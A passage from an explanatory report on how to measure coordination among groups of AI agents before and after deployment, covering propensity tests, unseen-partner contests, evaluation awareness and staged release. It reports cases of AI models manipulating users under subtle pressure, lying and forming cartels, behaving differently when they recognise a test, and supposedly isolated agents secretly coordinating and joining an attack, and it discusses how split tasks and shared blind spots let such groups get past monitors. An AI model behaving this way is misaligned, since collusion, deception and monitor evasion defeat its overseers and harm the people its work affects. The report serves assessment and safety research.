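
Another model graded the replies from 1 to 5. The two Claude models given the capability task got top marks on it. Across all seven models, subtle pressure raised the manipulation score, where 1 is best, by 1.17 points compared with open advocacy, and lowered the score for representing dissent fairly by 1.67 points. The table gives the manipulation scores of four models.

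| Model | Open advocacy | Subtle pressure | Overt manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 4B | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 |

Claude Haiku would look completely safe in a test that used only the overt request, because it refused or redirected that request every time. Shah and colleagues point out that refusal hides a model's propensity. Two models that refuse the obvious request can behave very differently when a similar request looks like ordinary work. An assessor should record refusals separately and include requests that an agent is likely to accept.

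This was a small pilot, and the main judge was itself a Claude model, although a second judge's scores were usually within one point. The drop under subtle pressure partly reflects obedience, since the user asks for brief caveats. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how much an assistant owes to people on the other side. The test involved one user and one model, so it measures a trait that a member would bring to a group, not how a group behaves.

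When Shah and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to identify everyone affected and represent opposing concerns accurately, its manipulation score under subtle pressure fell from 2.1 to 1.3, and its score for representing dissent rose from 3.2 to 4.4. A propensity reading therefore measures a model together with its instructions.

### Simulated dilemmas or separate properties

Many of the studies behind these readings put agents into simulated dilemmas. Cecilia Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues in *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that this is a poor way to evaluate agents, for four reasons.

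Simple games are too unlike real situations for their results to carry over, while complex games make it hard to distinguish cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Wording unrelated to the incentives can strongly affect what agents do, and descriptions of the classic games probably appear in their training data. Agents that pursue goals badly may cooperate through incompetence, which would give false reassurance. Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

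The third objection is somewhat weaker now, because Gemini 3 Pro suddenly defected in the last round, as a strategic player would. But the model may have learned this pattern from discussions of that game, so the result also illustrates the second objection.

Tilli proposes studying separate properties of agents instead. Researchers would find out how each property affects the outcomes of interactions, then measure how strongly a given agent has it. The list of properties came from a 2025 workshop. The last column of the table, a proposed link to the five dimensions, is not part of the essay.

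| Cluster | Some of its properties | Related dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental motives | Whom the agent is aligned with, altruism, spite, patience | Goal overlap |
| Modelling itself and others | Predicting others, judging whom to trust, knowing its own abilities | Mutual transparency |
| Communication and commitments | Credibility, keeping commitments, persuasion, deception | Communication and credible commitment |
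| Normative behaviour | Recognising norms, following them, punishing violations, proposing institutions | Shared institutions |
| Strategic behaviour | Pursuing goals consistently, finding equilibria, resisting exploitation | None in particular, but it affects all five |

Testing one property at a time lets researchers use many different tasks for each property, so the result does not depend on a single wording or story. Researchers can also see more easily whether a property changes as agents become more capable and, in some cases, can more easily write tasks that do not look like tests.

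Property tests need validation too. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* offers questions for 28 propensities. It treats cooperativeness and competitiveness as separate because an agent can be high on both, as in a team sport. One model wrote the questions from a set of definitions, and another used the same definitions to judge which levels of the propensity would lead to the right answer. The second model's range was within one level of the intended range at both ends for 83.2% of the questions, and matched it exactly for 30.5%. This shows that the questions fit their definitions fairly well, but not that an agent's score predicts what the agent will do.

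Test scores may not always match behavior. Reynolds cites a study by Jung and colleagues that ranked language models by their scores on psychological questionnaires written for people. The ranking did not match how the models behaved on related tasks. For sexism and racism, models that ranked higher on the questionnaires tended to rank lower on the tasks.

Tilli's own main doubt is that the list may leave out an important property or define one badly, in which case earlier results may lose their value. The properties also overlap, and an agent may show one in some groups but not in others. Most current models are trained to be helpful and harmless, so their propensities may reveal little about future agents trained for other purposes.

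For these reasons, Tilli would still use simulated scenarios to test predictions. Researchers would measure the agents' properties, predict how a group of them will interact, and then run the scenario to see whether the prediction was right.

The same procedure would work for the two invented groups. Before the test, the assessor would predict in writing that the copies would do better at dividing up a shared job and that the rivals would do better at trading with a supplier who has to deliver first. If the copies did better at both, then either the readings missed something or the assessor combined them wrongly, which only a test of the whole group could reveal.

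## What measurement before deployment can and cannot show

Even if the five readings predict a group's results on new tasks, they were taken with partners, tools and group sizes that the assessor chose. After release, customers, competitors and other developers make those choices, and the agents may change. How much a measurement reveals about later use depends on how closely the test resembled that use.

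### Partners nobody has tested

An assessor can't test an agent with every future partner, but can test it with partners its developers never saw, as the Concordia Contest did for language-model agents in 2024. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes the protocol and results. In Concordia, agents describe their intended actions in plain language, and a language model acting as game master determines the outcomes.

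Entrants developed their agents on public scenarios of five kinds: agreeing on a pub with friends, haggling over fruit, organising a strike, negotiating an alliance between two villages, and playing games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma on a reality show. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 scenarios that entrants had not seen. These varied the place, the period and the number of players, and added unfamiliar co-players.

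Each agent played in two arrangements. As a *resident*, its copies made up most of the population, which tested whether they kept cooperating with each other when a few outsiders might exploit them. As a *visitor*, it joined a majority of outsiders and had to work out their conventions. The outsiders included naive altruists, stubborn players and players who cooperated only if others did.

All 25 teams had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so they competed only on the code and instructions around it. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest score possible in a scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five entries did clearly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or following conventions. Several entrants reported that their agents had scored much higher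 on the public scenarios, so a test on familiar scenarios would have overstated the agents' ability.

The scale for the 0.426 score starts at the worst possible result rather than the result without coordination, so the score is not a share of the gains from cooperation. For example, if agents acting separately would have scored 0.3, a score of 0.426 would mean a coordination capacity of 0.18.

In a final round, the five leading entries and the rational agent played one another. The table gives their ratings under Elo, a system from chess in which a larger rating lead means a higher chance of winning.

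| Agent | Rank and rating with the organisers' co-players | Rank and rating in the final |
|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1 (1588) | 6 (1433) |
| Fluffyagent | 2 (1577) | 2 (1538) |
| Super Agent | 3 (1566) | 4 (1476) |
| Cgcal | 4 (1564) | 1 (1561) |
| Loss Aversion Agent | 5 (1562) | 3 (1533) |
| Rational agent | 16 (1477) | 5 (1459) |

The first-round leader came last in the second round, behind a baseline it had led by 111 points, and the fourth-placed agent won. Across the six agents, the rank correlation between the two rounds is −0.14, so the first ranking did not predict the second. Some of this is probably noise, since only 26 points separated first place from fifth, and a lead of that size means winning only about 54% of the time. Four other ways of ranking the first-round results put the eventual winner anywhere from second to thirteenth.

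Gemma 2 9B is far weaker than current models, and the unseen scenarios were variations on five known themes, so the scores are weak evidence of how agents in use today would perform. The protocol is still the best available way to test how an agent behaves with unknown partners. An assessor can apply it to a current agent by testing the agent as both resident and visitor, with several populations that include other developers' agents, and reporting the lowest and highest scores along with the average.

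The test should also describe partners to the agent in the same way they will be described in use. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) puts three current models in a simulated economy. Each model earns credits for completing tasks, pays 10 credits a round for its computation and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted its own shutdown if this gave 10,000 extra credits to a partner described as its "continuation", but almost never if the partner was described as a "fork", although the two descriptions were otherwise identical.

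### Behaviour that appears only in large groups

Silo-Bench found that coordination tends to get harder as groups grow, but a larger group can also behave in ways that a small one never does. Suppose one agent starts using a forbidden shortcut, and each agent that sees it has a 5% chance of copying it. In a group of five, the first agent has four observers and gains 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 imitators on average, so the habit soon dies out. In a larger group of identical agents, where 40 others see each agent's actions, the first agent gains two imitators on average, each of them gains about two more, and the habit spreads.

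There is some evidence, of uncertain strength, that bad behaviour can spread from agent to agent. Anderson (2026) argues that it can in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, but notes that agents already inclined to cheat may simply be easier to influence. He also cites an experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues in which the spread was easy to prevent.

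An assessor can run the group at several sizes and measure how many others an agent's action reaches and how often they copy it. If the product of these two numbers approaches 1 as the group grows, results from small groups no longer reliably predict how larger groups will behave. A sensible report would state the largest size tested and make no claim about larger groups.

### Models that recognise a test

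Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Perrault and Wilder checked 400 responses from each model for any mention that the situation might be an evaluation, a simulation or otherwise artificial.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told that future partners will see its choices | Told that it is in an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 5% | 29% |

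GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned a test in only 4 of its 400 responses, even though some of its instructions stated that it was being tested. A model can therefore fail to mention a test it has been told about, so Perrault and Wilder treat these rates as a minimum for how often the models recognise a test. If GLM 5.3 is as likely to mention a test when it recognises one unprompted as when it is told about one, its 19% mention rate would mean that it recognised the test in about 41% of cases. The models are also hard to compare because the researchers could read GLM's full reasoning but only summaries for the other two.

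*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very low rates of such remarks in its own tests and likewise treats them as a lower bound. It also cites an Anthropic experiment that suppressed this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by adjusting the model's internal states. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it, so the unadjusted results had made it look safer than it was.

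Awareness of being tested can also distort results in the other direction. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) points out that safety training may lead a model to behave better in a test, but that the model may also hold back less if it realises nothing real is at stake. In a cooperation test, it may pursue whatever it thinks will score well. The same test could overstate or understate how cooperative the model will be in use, depending on what the model infers.

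GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 both became less cooperative when Perrault and Wilder told them about the evaluation. Claude Fable 5.1, which had valued almost every partner's credits as much as its own, began to favour its own copies. But Perrault and Wilder also told the models that success meant a high average number of credits per model, which could explain the change by itself. Separating the two effects would take four conditions: telling the models only that this is a test, only the scoring rule, both, or neither.

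Realistic scenarios reduce the problem, and a developer with access to the model's internal states can repeat Anthropic's experiment on cooperation tests. An assessor without that access can at least report how much the result depends on runs in which the model mentions being tested. Suppose a model does so in 40% of runs and cooperates in 80% of the others. If its behaviour in that 40% is no guide to its behaviour in real use, its true cooperation rate could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. The range would be wider if the model also recognised some tests without mentioning them.

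Perrault and Wilder caution against dismissing a model's behaviour as unreal when the model recognises that it is being tested. Language models constantly infer what people expect of them, including in real use.

### Isolation as an untested assumption

Many measurements rely on the assessor knowing which agents can communicate. In July 2026, assessors at OpenAI could not rely on this. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated what happened. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

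If agents share information when they are supposed to be isolated, they can raise the baseline, which is meant to be the result without coordination. The better they are at coordinating secretly, the lower their measured coordination capacity will be. Suppose a group scores 20 when its members are truly isolated and 60 when they can talk, and the best achievable result is 100. Its coordination capacity is (60 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 0.5. If the "isolated" agents secretly share information and score 50, the assessor will calculate (60 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.2.

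Secret contact also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Margins of error usually assume independent runs. If the results of any two agents have a correlation of 0.1, 1,200 runs provide roughly as much information about the average as 10 independent ones. And if an agent used other agents' work, its score no longer measures what it can do alone.

Anthropic has the same problem as OpenAI. Anderson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

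Assessors should therefore test isolation before they rely on it. They can give each agent a unique, harmless code word and search the other agents' records for it, or use the task-assignment test for hidden channels described earlier. They also have to list everything the agents share, including software not intended for communication. A new tool can open a new channel, so they have to repeat the check whenever the tools change.

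Anderson draws four lessons from the July attack and other recent incidents, and each affects what an assessor should test. The first is that a group may lack the safety properties of its members. Agents that accept correction individually can resist it as a group, and an attacker can split a harmful job into parts that look harmless to a monitor watching one agent at a time. Tests of individual agents can't rule out either problem.

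Anderson's second lesson is that copies tend to fail together. Two monitors that each miss 1% of attacks will both miss one attack in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but one in 100 if they are copies with the same blind spot. He recommends using monitors from a different model family than the agents they watch. An assessor can check how much this helps by recording how often the monitor and the agents fail on the same cases.

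Third, Anderson expects groups that escape control to develop more ambitious goals than their members had, because an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit help. He calls the evidence from July mixed, since those agents pursued only the modest goal of passing their evaluation. Long test runs could show whether a group's goals become more ambitious over time.

Training agents to work together can make collusion more likely, while training them to resist other agents can cause conflict and make them harder to correct. An assessor who measures only collusion might approve a change that has made conflict worse.

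### Agents that change after the test

A developer can change an agent's behaviour with one round of training. Anderson describes how Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left this training out for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

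The mix of agents can also change even if no individual agent does. In CoopEval, selection drove out the only model that sometimes cooperated without a mechanism. Suppose 10% of the agents in a market exploit their partners and earn 20% more than the rest, and operators copy agents in proportion to their earnings. The exploiters' share reaches 41% after ten rounds and 81% after twenty. Their advantage might shrink as victims become scarce, but a test of the original mix would not show how the shares change.

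Assessors can run the same kind of selection in a simulation and report the group's score before and after. They can also let agents interact long enough to adapt to one another, then compare early rounds with late ones. Neither method accounts for what developers will do next, so assessors should report the exact model versions each result covers.

Measurements taken before deployment may stay accurate for longer in future. Perrault and Wilder found that a change in framing could greatly alter how current models treat one another, but they expect developers to train more stable dispositions into agents that work independently for long periods.

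### What a failed attempt proves

If a group fails to coordinate in all 50 independent runs of a test, the assessor can be 95% confident that its true success rate under those conditions is below 6%. This limit does not apply to other conditions. In the shared-store experiment, adding one sentence to the instructions took agents running GPT-6 Astra from almost never using each other's entries to always using them.

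A better test searches for conditions in which the agents succeed. *Fig* (2026) automates part of this search by altering existing games and generating new ones to bring out a chosen behaviour, such as cooperation or covert coordination. Across 50 scenarios, five models attempted to cooperate at an average rate of 79.6%. The scenarios were built to elicit cooperation, so this rate does not estimate how often the models would cooperate in ordinary use.

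*Inter-Agent Influence*, which tests persuasion, deception and coercion between agents, stresses the need to separate intent, attempt and effect. Agents that try to collude and fail have still shown a propensity to collude, and they might succeed with a better tool or a more skilful partner. If agents never try, they may still be capable of colluding but have no reason to.

The assessor should report how many scenarios, instructions and runs the search covered, so that readers can judge how much a failure means.

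### What an assessor can responsibly claim

The safest claim an assessor can make is a lower bound on coordination capacity under stated conditions. Suppose a group's average capacity over many runs is 0.60, with a standard error of 0.05. The assessor can say, with 95% confidence, that the group can realise on average at least 0.52 of the available gains with these models, instructions, tools and tasks. This does not show that the group will do so under other conditions.

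A lower bound is useful to a company that wants its agents to manage deliveries together, because it shows that they can. It is less useful to a regulator worried about price-fixing, who needs to know the most the agents could achieve. No number of failed attempts can establish that. An upper limit has to come from something outside the agents' control. For example, if every sale needs approval from a person who rejects any price above $10, the agents cannot charge more than that however well they collude, as long as the approval works.

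The second claim is a range of scores across partner populations. An agent might score 0.80 with its own copies, 0.55 with agents from other developers and 0.15 with stubborn partners. The average of 0.50 doesn't show this spread, and it would change with a different mix of partners. The lowest score is the worst result among the partners tested, and an untested partner could produce a lower one.

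The third part of a responsible claim is a list of changes that would require a new measurement. The triggers below are a proposal.

| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| A new model version or new instructions | That agent's readings and the whole-group test |
| A new kind of partner | Results with that partner, as resident and as visitor |
| A group larger than any in the test | The whole-group test at the new size |
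| A new tool or shared service | Communication, and whether isolated agents are still isolated |
| Live results outside the predicted range | The conditions that differ from the test |
| An incident in a similar system | The assumption that failed there |

Adding an expiry date is useful because some changes go unreported. For instance, an assessor may never learn that a supplier has replaced the model behind its agent.

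### Staged release and live observation

In a staged release, a developer gives an agent to a few users first and expands access only if the results stay within limits set in advance. The agent interacts with real partners in situations with real stakes, which reduces the problems of unknown partners and evaluation awareness. The developer can still stop the release if something goes wrong, unless it has published the model's weights, which it can't take back.

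The early stages of a release are too small to reveal rare failures. If 1,000 independent interactions pass without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At a million interactions a day, that would be 3,000 incidents. The first users may also be more careful than later ones, and a small release can't show behaviour that appears only in a large population. Each stage should therefore have its own predictions, and a clean result at one stage should not count as proof for the next.

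Researchers can study large populations by observing ones that already exist, but they then have less control over the conditions. The best-known example is MoltBook, a social network for AI agents. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) continuously collects its public profiles, posts and comments. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) used this archive to study how agents take on roles, spread information and solve tasks together.

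The study covered 2.73 million interactions among 90,704 agents, which separated very clearly into a core and a periphery. Most pieces of information spread to few agents, but a few spread very widely. The sizes of these cascades followed a power law with an exponent of 2.57. Under the usual definition of that exponent, cascades above a given size are only about 37 times as common as cascades above ten times that size. A short test could easily miss the largest cascades, which may matter most.

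*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* found that agents performed 0.88 standard deviations worse on joint tasks than a single-agent baseline. If both sets of results follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen group result would beat a randomly chosen single-agent result only about 27% of the time. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because the agents were not teams assembled for the tasks, and they may have differed from the baseline in more than the need to coordinate.

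*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examined MoltBook up to 8 February 2026, by which time 38,830 agents had written posts. Despite the network's size, the study found no agents that stayed at its centre over time. The network could still have had a clear core if the agents in it kept changing.

The public record is also limited as a measure of coordination because it shows what agents posted, but not their private instructions or what they would have done without seeing one another's posts. Two agents that post the same idea may be coordinating, or their operators may have given them similar prompts. A staged release can distinguish between these explanations if the developer gives a shared channel only to randomly chosen groups. Observation is better for discovering what to test and for noticing when live behaviour no longer matches laboratory results.

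### What guidance in 2026 asks for

Governments have begun to treat groups of agents as a separate problem, but have said little about how to measure them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for Australia's industry department, is the most relevant document, though it does not commit the government to any policy. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue in it that some failures arise between agents and can't be traced to any one of them, so organisations have to govern the whole system. They ask organisations to identify which of three settings an agent works in, choose controls to match, decide whether to deploy at all, and keep governing the system after release.

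The settings differ in who has authority over the agents, and this also determines what an assessor can test:

- **One organisation governs every agent.** The assessor can test the whole group and repeat the test after each change.
- **Several organisations share a set of rules.** A full test needs their cooperation, because no single member controls all the agents.
- **Agents meet in the open with no central authority.** Nobody can list the future partners, so the assessor has to sample likely ones and watch what happens after release.

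Reid and colleagues offer a range of possible controls without prescribing any. They list multi-agent evaluation among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill. For single agents, they point to Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* and to *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, from Australia's signals intelligence agency and its Five Eyes partners. Their 2026 interviews with industry suggest that few organisations deliberately connect several agents, so there is little real-world experience to check laboratory results against.

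The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, goes further in its September memo, which is advice and not official guidance. It calls for tests and sandboxes that cover conflict, collusion and hostile influence between agents, along with continuous monitoring, automatic containment and incident reporting. It suggests using liability, insurance and purchasing standards to give companies a reason to comply.

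Developers' published tests fall well short of this. In August 2026, Anderson found only two examples of multi-agent evaluation in system cards (developers' reports on new models): some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena.
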